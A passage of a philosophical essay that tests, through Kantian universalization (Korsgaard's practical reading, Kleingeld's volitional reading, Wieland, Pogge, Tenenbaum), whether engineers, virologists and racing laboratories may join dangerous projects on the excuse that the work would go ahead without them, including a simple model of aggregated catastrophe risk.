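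Mark Timmons treats the maxim as a causal law in an imagined world. According to Kleingeld's *A Defense and Development of the Volitional Self-Contradiction Interpretation* (2023), a maxim fails Timmons's test if nobody could act on it once it was a law, because people in that world would both act and not act on it. The ten engineers' maxim passes, since all ten can join at once even though three are enough. Kleingeld thinks the contradiction is instead between two things a person wills at the same time, acting on her maxim and the maxim's becoming a universal law. But she also accepts that some maxims fail because nobody can conceive of them as universal laws. Joining does not fail for that reason, because a world where everyone joins is easy to conceive.

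*El tipo de contradicción en los cuatro ejemplos de la primera fórmula* (Delgadillo Macías, 2021) compares nature to a formal system, which cannot contain two conflicting laws. The paper uses this to explain why Kant thought that nobody could universalize a maxim of suicide from self-love. A law by which self-love destroys life would conflict with the law by which self-love preserves it. Extending this argument to the indifferent maxim seems strained. The engineer also acts from self-love when she seeks pay and standing, and the missiles might eventually kill her, but her action only adds to a risk rather than ending her life. Self-love can preserve life in general while leading people to take risks. The argument would not apply to the virologist, whose purpose is to make the outcome less bad.

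Faviola Rivera-Castro's revision gives the critic a better chance of finding a contradiction. *Defending the Traditional Interpretations* describes this contradiction as one between an assumption in the maxim and the impossibility of that assumption once the maxim is a law. The excuse makes such an assumption, that the project would go ahead without the person who joins. If every qualified person has joined and the project needs all of them, the assumption is false for everyone.

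The assumption is false only in those circumstances, though. If there are more candidates than posts, or more staff than the project needs, it remains true even if everyone joins. And when it is false, that is partly because of the number of engineers and posts, which the maxim does not determine. The paper also makes two objections to Rivera-Castro's reading itself, that Kant never discusses the propositions a maxim presupposes and that it seems anachronistic to have him look for contradictions between propositions. The first objection is not very strong, since the borrower's plan obviously assumes that somebody will believe him.

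Furner's own revision, in *Kant’s Contradiction in Conception Test* (2017), also gives the maxim's purpose a role. In his universalized world, everyone who meets the maxim's condition must adopt its means and achieve its end. The racing maxim then leads to a contradiction if two rivals each consider the other less careful, because they cannot both have the technology first. The contradiction disappears if carefulness is a matter of fact rather than each rival's opinion, because the builders could finish in order of carefulness.

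Furner combines the logical reading with the practical one by including the end. How much this adds is in dispute. According to *Defending the Traditional Interpretations*, every maxim that fails the logical reading also fails the practical reading, because nobody can achieve a purpose through an impossible action. *Maxims and Practical Contradictions* argues that the practical reading catches no violations of perfect duty that the logical reading misses. If both are right, the engineer's excuse has already passed the contradiction in conception test whenever there is someone to spare. Korsgaard disagrees because she thinks an action can remain possible when everyone does it but no longer achieve what the person wanted.

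## Would universal joining defeat the joiner's own purpose?

On Korsgaard's practical reading, a maxim fails the contradiction in conception test if a person could not achieve its stated purpose once everyone with that purpose acted in the same way. She suggests imagining that the action has become the standard procedure for achieving the purpose. Her example is cheating in a college entrance examination. If every applicant cheated, the college would admit so many unsuitable students that it would drop the examination and choose people by some other method, and copying the answers would then get nobody in. Cheating works only while most applicants get in honestly, so it could never be the standard way into a college.

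The false promise fails for the same reason. The borrower's plan fails as soon as lenders stop believing people in his position. Sesardić doubted that universal lying would end the practice of promising, but this reading does not require the practice to end.

### Why a defeated purpose counts as a contradiction

Korsgaard answers the objection that a plan that would fail in an imaginary world is merely useless there, not contradictory. She relies on Kant's claim that hypothetical imperatives are analytic, because willing an end already includes willing the necessary means. Someone can wish for money and do nothing about it, but to will it is to regard oneself as the cause that will bring it about, and a cause works through means. If a person wills an end, knows the only way to reach it, and has no other reason to avoid that way, but still isn't moved to take it, she is acting as if she both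 did and did not will the end. Korsgaard regards this as a contradiction in practical reason, no weaker than a contradiction between two beliefs.

The borrower falls into such a contradiction when he universalizes his maxim, which rests on the advice that anyone who wants ready cash should make a false promise. By willing that everyone follow this advice, he wills a world in which false promises don't get people money, while relying on a false promise to get money himself.

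Korsgaard thinks this argument almost decisive. It shows that Kant had a notion of practical contradiction, but not that he had it in mind when he wrote that some maxims cannot even be thought as universal laws. Stapleford's complaint that the logical reading is more faithful to the text therefore has some force. Korsgaard concedes that Kant's language supports several readings, and she rests her case mostly on what the practical reading can do. One advantage is that it uses the same kind of contradiction in both tests. A maxim fails in conception if universalizing it defeats the purpose in the maxim, and fails in will if universalizing it defeats a purpose that every rational will has. So to show that the excuse fails in conception, a critic must show that the disaster would defeat the joiner's own purpose, not just that it would happen.

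### The practical reading as a formal logic

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, translated this reading into a modal logic, a formal language that in this case has operators for willing, causing and acting for a purpose. Olson hopes that AI agents could use it to judge actions without a programmer first listing what is right and wrong. The Formula of the Universal Law Logic represents a maxim as an action *A* done for a purpose *P*. Anyone who acts on the maxim wills *P* and takes *A* to be a cause of *P*. The corresponding universal law is that everyone who wills *P* does *A*. The maxim is permissible if and only if no contradiction follows when a person wills both the maxim and the law, given the facts about her world. For a person *a*, a contradiction in conception has this form:

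Wills(*a*, Causes(*A*, *P*)) and Wills(*a*, not-Causes(*A*, *P*))

She wills that her action bring about her purpose, and she also wills that it not do so.

Olson proves this for Korsgaard's example of a job candidate who murders a rival. The murderer's purpose is to be hired over the rival and to hold the job securely. The proof relies on the facts that murdering rivals secures a job only if nobody murders the murderer, and that somebody else wants to be hired over her. Under the universal law, that other person murders her. She therefore wills a world in which murder does not secure the job, while relying on murder to secure it.

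Such a proof is sound only if its factual assumptions are true. For the false promise, Olson assumes that people believe promises to repay only if nobody ever makes a false one. This is too strong, since people still lend money in a world with swindlers. Olson acknowledges that the logic cannot yet express words like "few" and "most". That limitation matters here because the danger of a project probably depends on how many people join it.

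Olson also leaves circumstances out of maxims, because people could tailor them to get the verdict they want. The engineer's excuse, "whenever it would go ahead without me", is a circumstance, so the maxim becomes "To gain pay and standing, I will join a dangerous project", and the law is that everyone who wants pay and standing does so. Farmers and nurses want pay too, and if they all left to design missiles, the engineer's salary would soon buy nothing. But a maxim of making medical scanners for a salary would fail in the same way, and making scanners isn't wrong. To test whether the missiles' danger makes a difference, one has to restrict the law to people who have the ability and opportunity to do the work.

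### Does the engineer keep her salary?

Under this restricted law, every engineer who could work on missiles does so for pay and standing. Wages might fall as more people apply, and a job that every engineer has may not bring much standing. The same would be true if they all worked on scanners, so crowding cannot be the objection to missile work. Missile work also differs from cheating, which depends on other people's honesty, because a firm can keep paying its engineers no matter how many others want the job. If anything defeats the engineer's purpose, then, it must be the danger of the work.

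Korsgaard's example of killing a rival for a job suggests how universal joining could defeat the joiner's purpose. If everyone killed to get jobs, the murderer would probably be killed as well. But the murderer's maxim mentions only the job, so staying alive seems to be a separate purpose. If the test relied on separate purposes, a person would need to know what else she wanted before applying it, and people with different desires would get different results. Korsgaard replies that staying alive is not separate, because nobody can have a job without being alive. She generalizes the point using Mill's idea that any good is worth little to people who could lose it at any moment. She argues that wanting something includes wanting to be secure in having it.

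The engineer presumably wants her salary in this sense. Money in the bank is no use to her if a war destroys the bank and the city where she meant to spend it. Her maxim then leads to a contradiction in five steps:

1. She wills that everyone able to join a dangerous project do so, for secure pay and standing.
2. If they all join, the projects cause a catastrophe.
3. Joining brings secure pay and standing only if there is no catastrophe.
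4. She therefore wills a world in which joining does not bring them.
5. By acting on her maxim, she wills that joining does bring them.

The second step can't be established by logic, because it is an empirical claim about missiles and wars. If universal joining would leave every engineer comfortable for life, the maxim passes. How likely the catastrophe has to be is also a problem for the contradiction in will test.

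The engineer can also object that the first step leaves out her condition, which is that she joins only when the project would go ahead without her. The ten engineers would follow this rule if they all joined or if they all declined, and the catastrophe follows only if they join.

A more serious difficulty is that the murderer's plan works in the real world and fails only in an imagined one where everyone adopts his maxim, whereas the engineer already expects the real project to go ahead. If it is going to end in catastrophe, her savings are insecure whether or not anyone else adopts her maxim. If somebody else would take her post, the project has the same number of staff either way, and universalizing her maxim may add no danger. She would be foolish to count on her pension, but she would not be relying on other people's restraint. The argument is stronger if many engineers now refuse such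 work and the projects are slower or fewer as a result. Universal joining would then make the world more dangerous, and her comfortable retirement depends partly on the people who turned the firm down.

The security argument also has trouble with people who want their money soon. Korsgaard admits that it does not cover someone who kills for revenge, because he wants an immediate result and not a lasting possession. Similarly, an engineer who needs money for surgery next month has no purpose that a war in ten years could spoil. It would be odd if the test allowed her to join but condemned her colleague for joining, only because he saves his wages and she spends hers at once.

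A rival to Korsgaard's reading may avoid this. Wilson argues in *Moral Health, Moral Prosperity, & Universalization in Kant's Ethics* that a maxim must be fit to be a universal law consistent with the integrity and effective exercise of rational agency. A war that kills millions of rational agents is hard to reconcile with that, even if the engineer has already spent her pay. But the objection would then rest on the value of rational agency rather than on her own purpose.

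### Investments that endanger the financial system

In *Imprudence and Immorality*, Scharding (2015) used the same kind of test on the investments that preceded the 2008 financial crisis. One rule Scharding considers is to invest in "abstruse" instruments whenever one believes that this will maximize profit. These instruments are so complicated and interconnected that investors struggle to work out the risk. One example is Abacus 2004-1, a set of bets Goldman Sachs created on whether borrowers would repay their loans. The asset manager GSC Partners took a position that required no money at the start, but it could have lost a fortune if the borrowers defaulted.

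If every firm followed this rule, some of the bets would fail. Because the firms depend on one another's payments, even those that had bet correctly would lose money. They would refuse to lend to firms that had defaulted, and without credit nobody could invest. A firm that makes abstruse investments therefore needs other firms to be more cautious, so that some are still solvent and willing to lend when the bets fail. Scharding concludes that the rule defeats itself.

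The other rule is to take greater risks when one expects a rescuer to cover the losses. In August 2007 Fannie Mae, a mortgage company with close ties to the American government, asked to buy another $150 billion of mortgages in a falling market, and many investors assumed the government stood behind it. Scharding argues that if everyone invested this way, the government would have to tax the winners to rescue the losers, and nobody would risk money if everyone ended up with the same amount. Alternatively, the government would come to own the firms it rescued, and people would have no private property left to invest. Neither argument is as convincing as the one about credit. A tax can take part of a profit and leave enough to make the risk worthwhile, and a government can own some large banks without owning everything.

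Scharding prohibits such investments only when they put the economic system itself at risk with more than some probability *P*, which Scharding leaves unspecified. The prohibition rests on the principle that a firm may never act in a way that would, if everyone did it, destroy what the firm needs in order to act.

The engineer similarly needs a functioning society, since without one nobody can pay her. The case also shows that a maxim can still fail when it includes the excuse. GSC could have said that another firm would take its side of the bet, but if every firm invested for that reason, credit would still collapse.

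The parallel is weaker in other respects. Investing stops when credit collapses, whereas missile work can continue through a war and may even pay better. The reckless investor also clearly needs cautious firms, while the engineer benefits from other people's refusals only if those refusals actually hold the projects back. And missiles may fall on people far away without affecting her salary. Universalizing partly weakens this last point, however, because engineers in the country where the missiles fall would also be building missiles for pay.

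### Can everyone join to make things safer?

Suppose that everyone adopts the virologist's mitigating maxim and is as careful as he is. No post would then go to someone less careful, so the maxim's condition for joining would never be met. This would not defeat his purpose, because he wanted to keep careless people out of the laboratory and there would be none. On the practical reading, Korsgaard answers Bradley's objection about helping the poor in a similar way. She argues that the purpose is to relieve the poor, and that a world without poverty achieves this better.

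His maxim also passes if the people who share it differ in how careful they are and judge one another correctly. The most careful candidate then accepts the post, because it would otherwise go to someone less careful, and the rest leave it to her.

The result changes if everyone merely believes that the others are less careful. If ten candidates each believe this about the other nine, at most one of them can be right. All ten would accept a post, so a laboratory with ten vacancies could fill them all, including with people who would otherwise have refused on principle. If these people are talented and no more careful than anyone else, the dangerous experiments go faster, even though each of them joined to reduce the project's harm.

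Part of this failure would occur without universalizing, since a candidate who wrongly thinks himself the most careful would achieve nothing even if he alone acted on the maxim. Universalizing matters because it brings in the people whose refusals had kept the laboratory short of staff. If no refusals had kept it short of staff, the candidates would still be mistaken, but their mistake would not produce Korsgaard's kind of contradiction.

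In the universalized world, everyone knows about the law, so the virologist would know that the other nine are just as sure of their superior caution as he is. Even if his belief is true, his confidence would be poor evidence for it. He needs better evidence, and he has it in the other finalist's record. If he joins only when he has such evidence, his maxim is much safer than one that requires only a good opinion of himself.

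### Can everyone try to be first?

If everyone builds a technology in order to have it first, most of them must fail, because only one can be first. This apparent practical contradiction does not by itself show that joining is wrong, since most runners in a race must also fail to win, and nobody thinks it wrong to enter.

McCarty's *False Negatives of the Categorical Imperative* (2015) argues that when a maxim seems to fail Kant's test even though the action is permissible, better wording solves the problem. As Wieland reports the argument, "To get rich, I will finish first" leads to a contradiction, because not everyone can finish first. If winning is instead the runner's purpose, she may still achieve it even if everyone runs as hard as they can, though her chances are worse, as they are in any competition. The racing maxim already has this form, so on McCarty's treatment it seems to pass.

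A gold medal is the same however hard the other runners race, but a technology may be less safe when every laboratory hurries to build it. If precautions take time, the careful builder must either keep them and risk losing, or drop them and become as careless as the rivals he wanted to beat. By dropping them, he might finish first and still defeat his own purpose, since he presumably mentioned his rivals' carelessness in his maxim because he wanted the technology to be in careful hands. McCarty's rewording removes the contradiction about who wins, but it does not help if universal racing makes the winner's technology less safe. If precautions take no time, this objection no longer applies.

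### Does the joiner make an exception of himself?

Korsgaard thinks her test detects unfairness. Someone whose action works only because most people don't do it is using their restraint, as a free rider does. Piper (2012), in *Kant's Two Solutions to the Free Rider Problem*, describes the free rider as someone who takes the liberty of breaking an existing law for personal gain "provided that others continue to obey it". The engineer's excuse has the opposite condition, since she joins provided that others will build the missile too.

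The joiner may still want other people to hold back. Suppose she signs a public appeal asking engineers to stay out of missile work, then takes a missile job because the firm would manage without her. She wants staying out to be the rule for everyone else. Piper argues that hypocrites, who uphold the social contract in public and break it in private, undermine it, while renegades, who openly declare what they are doing, do not. But an engineer who never signed anything, and would be glad to see all her classmates at the firm, is neither a hypocrite nor an exception to a rule.

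The diagnosis also applies to people who do nothing wrong. A tennis player acts on the maxim "To avoid waiting for an empty court, I will play tennis on Sunday morning." If everyone with that purpose played on Sunday morning, the courts would be full and she would have to wait. Her maxim therefore fails the test. Barbara Herman gives similar examples, such as going to the cinema at six because the crowds come at eight. Allen Wood concludes that Korsgaard's test is mistaken, because many harmless actions succeed only if other people choose differently. In his view, free riding is wrong because it violates some duty that everyone already has, and the test cannot supply that duty.

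Thomas Pogge tried to repair the test by changing who acts on the maxim in the imagined world. In a simple version, only people who actually prefer the action as a means to their purpose would perform it. Most people would rather do something else on Sunday morning, so the courts stay empty and the tennis player passes. But a man who wants to take a slave might also pass, since many people reject slavery on moral grounds and would not copy him. Pogge's version therefore includes everyone who would prefer the action if they had no moral objection to it. Far more people might then take slaves, and the man would probably be enslaved himself.

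This repair makes the engineer's position look worse. Moral objections keep some people out of missile work. In Pogge's imagined world, those people would all take the job if they liked the pay, so if their refusals have been slowing missile development, she has been relying on their scruples. But the repair is hard to apply, because nobody knows how many people would join if they thought it was morally fine. Samuel Kerstein adds that even people who thought slavery was permissible might decline to keep slaves for non-moral reasons. Engineers, too, might avoid missile work because they find it dull or fear for their safety.

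### Joining when everyone would prefer that nobody did

Wieland proposes leaving other people's preferences out of the universalizing and asking whether the agent cares about them. The tennis player could hold the maxim of playing on Sunday morning unless too many others would also prefer to play then. If everyone held it, she could still find a court. The fisher who skips his share of cleaning the lake does so regardless of whether the others would rather skip theirs. If everyone did that, the lake would stay dirty and he would lose his living. On this view, he acts wrongly because he is indifferent to what the others want.

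The tennis player can pass the test without surveying anyone, as long as she would stay at home if too many others wanted to play. Someone who would turn up on Sunday regardless of what others wanted fails, even if the courts happen to be empty, and Wieland accepts this result. The idea comes from Kleingeld's example of a dictator who subjects people to dangerous medical experiments, one of whom sincerely consents. The dictator still wrongs the person who consents, because the dictator would have gone ahead without that consent.

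Suppose that each of the ten engineers wants a good salary but cares more that nobody builds the missile. Each joins because the other nine have joined. Although each has followed the others' conduct accurately, all ten like the outcome less than if nobody had joined. Wieland's proposal would have each adopt the maxim "To gain pay and standing, I will join unless the others would also prefer that nobody did." If everyone acted on this maxim, nobody would join, and they would have to earn their salaries elsewhere. Joining regardless of the others' preferences would defeat their stronger wish that the missile not be built.

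This diagnoses the excuse better than the charge of making an exception does. The ten engineers all behave alike, so none is relying on the others to hold back, but each ignores what the others would choose. But the diagnosis holds only if the engineers want the missile not to exist. Wieland grants that a fisher who does not care about the lake, perhaps because he can earn money another way, runs into no contradiction. An engineer who does not mind the missile would likewise pass, unless the security argument shows that she needs peace to enjoy her salary. The test is therefore hardest on people with misgivings, who are also the most likely to say that someone else would do the work anyway.

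It is also unclear whose preferences count. Wieland extends the proposal to people who suffer from an action, since a slave owner ignores whether others prefer to be enslaved. People who live within range of the missile presumably prefer that it not exist. If their preference were decisive, a country could hardly build any weapon, even one it needed to defend itself. The proposal needs a way to weigh the preferences of colleagues, rivals and potential victims against one another.

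Finding out what people prefer can also be difficult. Wieland discusses a husband who leaves the housework to his wife because she says she prefers to do it. She may have come to prefer it only because she has done it for years without help, so he has to ask what she really wants, perhaps after doing his share for a few months. Engineers who say they are happy to build missiles may likewise have given up hope of stopping them. To learn what they really prefer, a newcomer would have to ask what they would choose if the project could still be stopped.

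Wieland allows people in a competition to try their hardest regardless of what others prefer. Someone who wants a job, for example, may work as hard as possible to get it even though the other applicants want it too. A laboratory that defends its racing by this comparison would first have to find out whether its rivals would rather stop. Job applicants generally want the job to exist, but rival laboratories may each prefer that nobody build the technology. In that case they are more like the fishers, who all want a clean lake and all have a reason to stay at home.

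## Could a rational agent will that everyone joins?

An engineer who spends her pay at once and does not mind missiles can pass the contradiction in conception test, because universal joining defeats no purpose that her maxim mentions. The contradiction in will test is harder for her to escape. It rests on what every rational agent wills, whatever her maxim says, just as Kant relied on everyone's need for help when he rejected the maxim of never helping. A critic can argue against joining on the same pattern:

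1. A finite rational agent wills the means to her ends, including ends she has not adopted yet.
2. She can pursue almost no ends unless she stays alive and the society around her keeps working.
3. If everyone who could join a dangerous project did so, they would gravely endanger her life and her society.
4. She therefore cannot consistently will that everyone join.

The engineer's maxim does not always lead to a world where everyone joins, since all ten engineers could also decline. But if enthusiasts have already staffed the project, everyone else joins under her law, and people usually offer the excuse for joining projects that are already under way.

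### What every rational agent wills

Korsgaard suggested that some purposes belong essentially to the will, such as being effective in pursuing one's ends and being free to adopt new ones. Whatever the engineer wants, she wants to be able to get it, so a world that destroys this ability defeats a purpose she cannot give up. Korsgaard only sketched the idea, and Kleingeld (2017), in *Contradiction and Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, objected that it was an auxiliary assumption Kant's formula could do without.

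Kleingeld later found a similar premise in the *Groundwork*. Kant contrasts human beings with God, who makes something actual just by willing it. Human beings have to will means to their ends, and a person cannot predict what she will want in ten years or what she will need to get it. A rational person therefore wills, in general, the ability to achieve her ends, whatever they turn out to be. Kant uses this idea to argue that a man who neglects his talents cannot will that everyone do the same, because as a rational being he wills the development of capacities that could serve "all sorts of possible purposes".

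This premise covers people the security argument didn't cover. The engineer who needs money for surgery next month will have other purposes once she recovers. The premise doesn't assume that she is selfish, since she needs means for her altruistic ends too. Even an engineer who is dying may want her children to live in peace. The premise leaves out only people with no ends beyond next month, and there can't be many of them.

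Someone might say he would accept ruin. Kleingeld discusses a similar character, who will neither give help nor accept it. In 2017 she thought his maxim might avoid the contradiction, but by 2023 she had concluded that it probably fails too, because he sets himself ends while rejecting means that some of them require. A person who says he would accept the collapse of society but still plans for his retirement makes the same mistake.

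### Willing a maxim as one's own and as a law

Commentators usually leave out the words "at the same time" when they restate the Formula of Universal Law, but Kleingeld thinks those words are essential. On her reading, an agent must be able to will a maxim as a universal law while also willing it as their own. A maxim fails if these two acts of will contradict each other, which she calls a volitional self-contradiction.

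In Kleingeld's simplest example, someone who wills that she eat chocolate and also that nobody eat it contradicts herself, because "nobody" includes her. If she wills only that nobody *else* eat it, she may be greedy, but she is consistent. Kleingeld finds the same structure in Kant's notes from the 1760s, where he says that a thief wills something from a private perspective and rejects it from a public one.

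A maxim can fail the contradiction in will test even if everyone could act on it. Kleingeld first read the man who refuses to help as holding a two-part maxim: never to help others, but to want their help when he needs it. If he wills this maxim as a law, he wills a world where nobody helps anyone, while the maxim commits him to wanting help.

Many people who join dangerous projects seem to hold a long maxim of this kind. An engineer might think, "I will join whenever others would build the missile without me, but I wish nobody would build it." Kleingeld explains that Kant can use "wish" for a disposition to will something in circumstances that do not yet exist. The engineer has such a disposition if she would stop the missile given the chance. When she asks whether her maxim could be a law, she imagines deciding what everyone will do, so she imagines having that chance. To will the law,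 she would have to use the chance to make everyone build the missile.

Kleingeld argued in 2021 that people who act wrongly do not actually will both sides of the contradiction, because they want a different law for everyone else. The engineer who hopes that others will stop, and joins because they haven't, is in this position, so she need not be confused in real life. She finds the contradiction only when she asks whether everyone could adopt her principle.

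She could also avoid it by ceasing to care whether the missile exists. If the verdict depended on her regret, engineers without regrets would pass, and the test would resemble the Golden Rule, which Kleingeld criticizes for giving a masochist and a socialite different answers. A critic who wants a verdict that covers every engineer has to leave the wish out of the maxim and return to the premise about means. The conflict is then between willing that everyone join and willing the ability to achieve one's ends.

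### Walschots's and Timmermann's objections

Kleingeld added that premise in response to Michael Walschots and other critics, who argued that the egoist's wish for help did not belong in his maxim. They thought the wish expressed his desire for happiness, which Kant says all human beings have, and concluded that her reading still needed an essential purpose. Kleingeld agreed that her account should also work for the short maxim of never helping. She still denies that willing the means is a further purpose, since it is already part of willing any end.

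Her revision is closer to Korsgaard's account than her original paper was. In both accounts, the short maxim fails because of something that every rational agent wills but the maxim does not mention. The argument against joining can therefore use either account.

Walschots also doubted that a contradiction between two acts of will adds anything when a maxim is inconceivable as a universal law. Kleingeld compares such a maxim to a learner driver who cannot start the engine and therefore fails the driving test, not a separate test of starting engines. This dispute does not affect the maxim of joining, because a world where everyone joins is easy to conceive.

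Timmermann's (2018) objection in *A Tale of Two Conflicts* matters more here. He accepts that Kant's "at the same time" is important, but argues that the agent belongs to the universalized world, so the test still takes place there. He thinks the conflict Kleingeld describes is a different one, within the will of a person who acts immorally. He concludes that Korsgaard's practical reading remains largely intact.

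As Kleingeld presents his view, the question is whether a rule adopted for prudent reasons still makes sense as a means once everyone follows it. An engineer in a world where everyone joins can still collect her salary, at least for a while, so her rule may still make sense. But if she stands outside that world and asks whether she could will it, she also has to consider everything else she wills.

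Kleingeld replies that an agent can be part of the imagined world without answering the question from inside it. Kant's examples always concern the man who is reflecting, and Kant never tells him to first take up the standpoint of someone in that world. She adds that a person in that world could not sensibly ask whether her maxim might *become* a law, because it would already be one. This point is weaker than it looks, since Kant sometimes writes only that a maxim must be able to "hold" as a universal law. But her main reply seems right, because people ask Kant's question before acting, when they still have all their other ends.

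### Projects that only risk a catastrophe

The contradiction is less clear for the engineer than for the man who refuses to help. He wills a world where nobody will help him, while she wills a world that may end in disaster, and willing the risk of a loss is not the same as willing the loss.

The other cases also involve chance, however. The man who refuses to help others is comfortable and may never need help himself. Kleingeld argues that a maxim of killing out of hatred fails because a person who wills it as a law wills that others kill him if they hate him. Perhaps nobody hates him. So a maxim can fail the test even when harm to the agent is not certain. The harm must be more than barely possible, though, or no rational agent could will that everyone drive a car.

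How great the danger is depends partly on how many projects there are. Suppose each one has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that ruins everybody, and that these chances are independent. One project ends safely with probability 0.99, and *n* projects all end safely with probability 0.99ⁿ. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore:

1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

| Number of projects | Chance of at least one catastrophe | Percentage points added by the last project |
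|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.99 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.91 |
| 50 | 39.5% | 0.61 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 0.37 |

In this model, the tenth project is not harmless just because nine others would go ahead anyway. Those nine already bring a risk of 8.6%, but they will probably end safely. The tenth adds the risk that all nine end safely and it does not, which is 0.99⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.91%. That is more than nine-tenths of the 1% risk it would bring if nobody else were building anything.

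The excuse that one more project adds negligible risk gets stronger as the other projects get more dangerous. With a thousand projects, catastrophe is almost certain, and the last one adds less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point to the risk. A builder can call his own contribution negligible only if he thinks the others have already made disaster almost certain.

These figures apply to the racing maxim, under which a person starts another project. The missile engineer joins an existing firm and so does not add a project. But if a shortage of willing engineers has been limiting the number of projects, universal joining could add some.

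Independence is a strong assumption. It means that one project's outcome has no bearing on the others' chances. If all ten builders use the same faulty design, their projects may all be safe or all fail together. In the extreme case, the ten have a combined risk of only 1%, and the tenth adds nothing. If each project's own risk is 1%, the total for ten must lie between 1% and 10%, so the formula's 9.6% is close to the worst case.

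Competition may also change each project's risk. If haste doubles it to 2%, ten projects bring a total risk of 18.3%, and a builder who joins the race is partly to blame for the extra danger in his rivals' laboratories. But a careful builder might discover a defence that makes the other projects safer. The simple formula leaves out this kind of benefit, which someone acting on the racing maxim probably hopes for.

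### May a rational agent accept the risk?

A defender of joining can reply that rational people often take risks. The technology might cure diseases, and so provide people with means to their ends as well as threatening them. The defender could conclude that a rational agent can accept a 9.6% risk of catastrophe for a large enough benefit.

This reply barely helps the engineer, because her maxim covers any dangerous project that would go ahead without her, even a useless one. If everyone acted on it, all such projects would have the staff they needed. She could restrict her maxim to projects whose benefits justify their risks, but then her defence would be those benefits, and she would hardly need to add that somebody else would do the work.

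The virologist can use the reply more easily. If people judge one another's caution correctly, laboratories would be safer in a world where everyone acts on the mitigating maxim, and a rational agent could will that world. The racing maxim is an intermediate case because its aim is safety, but if everyone acted on it, there may be more projects, all of them rushed.

Kantians have particular difficulty trading risks against benefits because they hold that persons have a dignity that no quantity of things can outweigh. If any chance of violating that dignity ruled out an action, almost no action would be permissible, since even driving a friend to the airport might kill a pedestrian. In *Kantian Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Bjorndahl, London and Zollman say Kantians have neglected this problem. They propose a category of morally insignificant risk, which would let people seek material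 benefits at some risk to dignity while keeping the distinction between persons and things. In *Ignoring the Improbable*, Barrington (2022) classes this among proposals to ignore sufficiently small chances of violating a duty.

That seems a sensible way to permit the trip to the airport, but a 1% chance of ruining everybody hardly seems insignificant. Even if it were, ignoring small risks one at a time can leave people with a large one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates the problem with a case from Frank Jackson and Michael Smith. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can stop each of them only by shooting him. The marksman may shoot a murderer but not someone who endangers others innocently. Each skier has the same small probability *p* of being innocent, so the chance that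 at least one is innocent is 2*p* − *p*². If the highest permitted risk lies between *p* and 2*p* − *p*², the marksman may shoot either skier but not both.

Builders can create the same problem. If the limit were 5%, every project with a 1% risk would fall well below it, but six such projects together would carry a 5.9% risk. A person who tests a maxim as a universal law has to will all the projects at once, so she cannot approve them one by one.

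If everyone drives, somebody will almost certainly die. She can still accept universal driving if she considers the risk to each individual, as Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch suggest, instead of the risk that someone or other will be harmed. Universal driving leaves each person fairly safe, and nearly everyone gains from it. Projects that could cause a catastrophe for everybody are different because they all threaten the same people. If a hundred projects each carry an independent 1% risk of such a catastrophe, each person faces a total risk of about 63%.

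In *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, Tenenbaum (2017) objects to judging single acts by the risk to each individual. He imagines a man whose car will release a virus if he drives to buy running shoes. The virus will almost certainly kill someone, but each person's chance of dying is only about one in seven billion. It would obviously be wrong for him to drive. Kant's test can explain why, even if one counts only the risk to each individual. If all seven billion people made such a trip once, each person's chance of dying would be roughly 63%, about the same as with the hundred projects.

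Tenenbaum himself thinks that endangering someone is a different kind of act from killing him, with its own rules, and shouldn't be treated as a fraction of a killing. People may endanger a life only to secure a very significant good, though they may impose trivial risks for small goods. A high-speed car chase might be justified to stop a murderer, but not to get an apology from a driver who cut in. By these rules, pay and status are poor reasons to join a gravely dangerous project, but preventing a worse disaster might be a good one.

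He also thinks that a series of acts can amount to endangering someone even if each act imposes only a small risk. If a man may not fire a six-chamber gun with four bullets in it at Mary, he may not fire six such guns with one bullet in each at her either, because the chance that at least one shot goes off is about the same. But not every series works like this. A criminal court system will eventually punish some innocent people, but most people think it is permissible to have one. It would be wrong, however, to punish a particular woman who is almost certainly innocent, even if this somehow reduced the number of wrongful convictions.

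The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a condition from the philosopher Hansson that helps us judge whether the hundred projects are more like the guns or the courts. Exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Courts can meet this condition because they protect the people they might wrongly convict. Engineers who build missiles for pay expose children and farmers to the danger without sharing the salary with them. A medical programme that offered everyone its cures would have a better claim to meeting the condition.

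A race between laboratories has a similar problem. Kleingeld notes that Kant approved of competitive games, which he described as peaceful battles. Players try to win, but within rules and with their opponents' consent. Even if all the laboratories agreed to race, the people outside them would not have agreed to it.

People also differ in how much risk they will accept. A cautious person might prefer a policy that prevents rare fatal accidents to one that adds more to the average lifespan by cleaning the air, and neither preference seems irrational. Kleingeld says that Kant's test should give the same result whoever applies it, so it can condemn a law only if no rational agent could accept the risk. Probably no rational agent could accept a 63% chance of losing the means to almost everything they might want in return for other people's salaries, but some might accept a 1% chance in return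 for a cure for cancer. There is probably no exact percentage at which the answer changes. Tenenbaum argues that the line between imposing a trivial risk and endangering someone is similarly vague.

### Is this an appeal to bad consequences?

All these percentages may seem to support Mill's complaint that Kant had found only bad consequences, not contradictions.

The critic argues against joining on the grounds that the engineer already wills the means to her ends and that universal joining threatens to remove them. This argument does not use the badness of a catastrophe as a premise. If universal joining led only to the loss of every old painting, that would be terrible, but most people could still pursue their ends, so the argument would not apply.

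Kleingeld argues that a maxim with good consequences can also fail the test. Her example is the maxim of using a few people, without their consent, to save a greater number. If everyone acted on it, bystanders would push heavy men in front of runaway trolleys, and surgeons would secretly kill suitable passers-by for their organs. More people would survive, provided the killers calculated correctly. She argues that the maxim still fails because anyone who wills it as a law wills that others kill him when doing so would save more people, whether or not he consents. He would be willing both the destruction of his own will and the means to his ends.

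Her verdict separates Kant's test from an appeal to consequences, but one can dispute it. Each person would have a better chance of a long life in that world, so someone who wants the means to his future ends might have reason to choose it. Kleingeld herself points out that the maxim passes on Korsgaard's reading for much the same reason. If a rational agent may accept a small chance of being killed for a larger chance of being saved, the test comes closer to the weighing of consequences that Mill described.

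Mill's charge also has some force because the critic needs facts about the world. Kleingeld wrote in 2017 that Kant asks about the necessary and immediate implications of a maxim's becoming a law, not its probable effects over time. This reading works well for false promises but is awkward for the argument against joining, because a catastrophe would be a probable effect of everyone joining.

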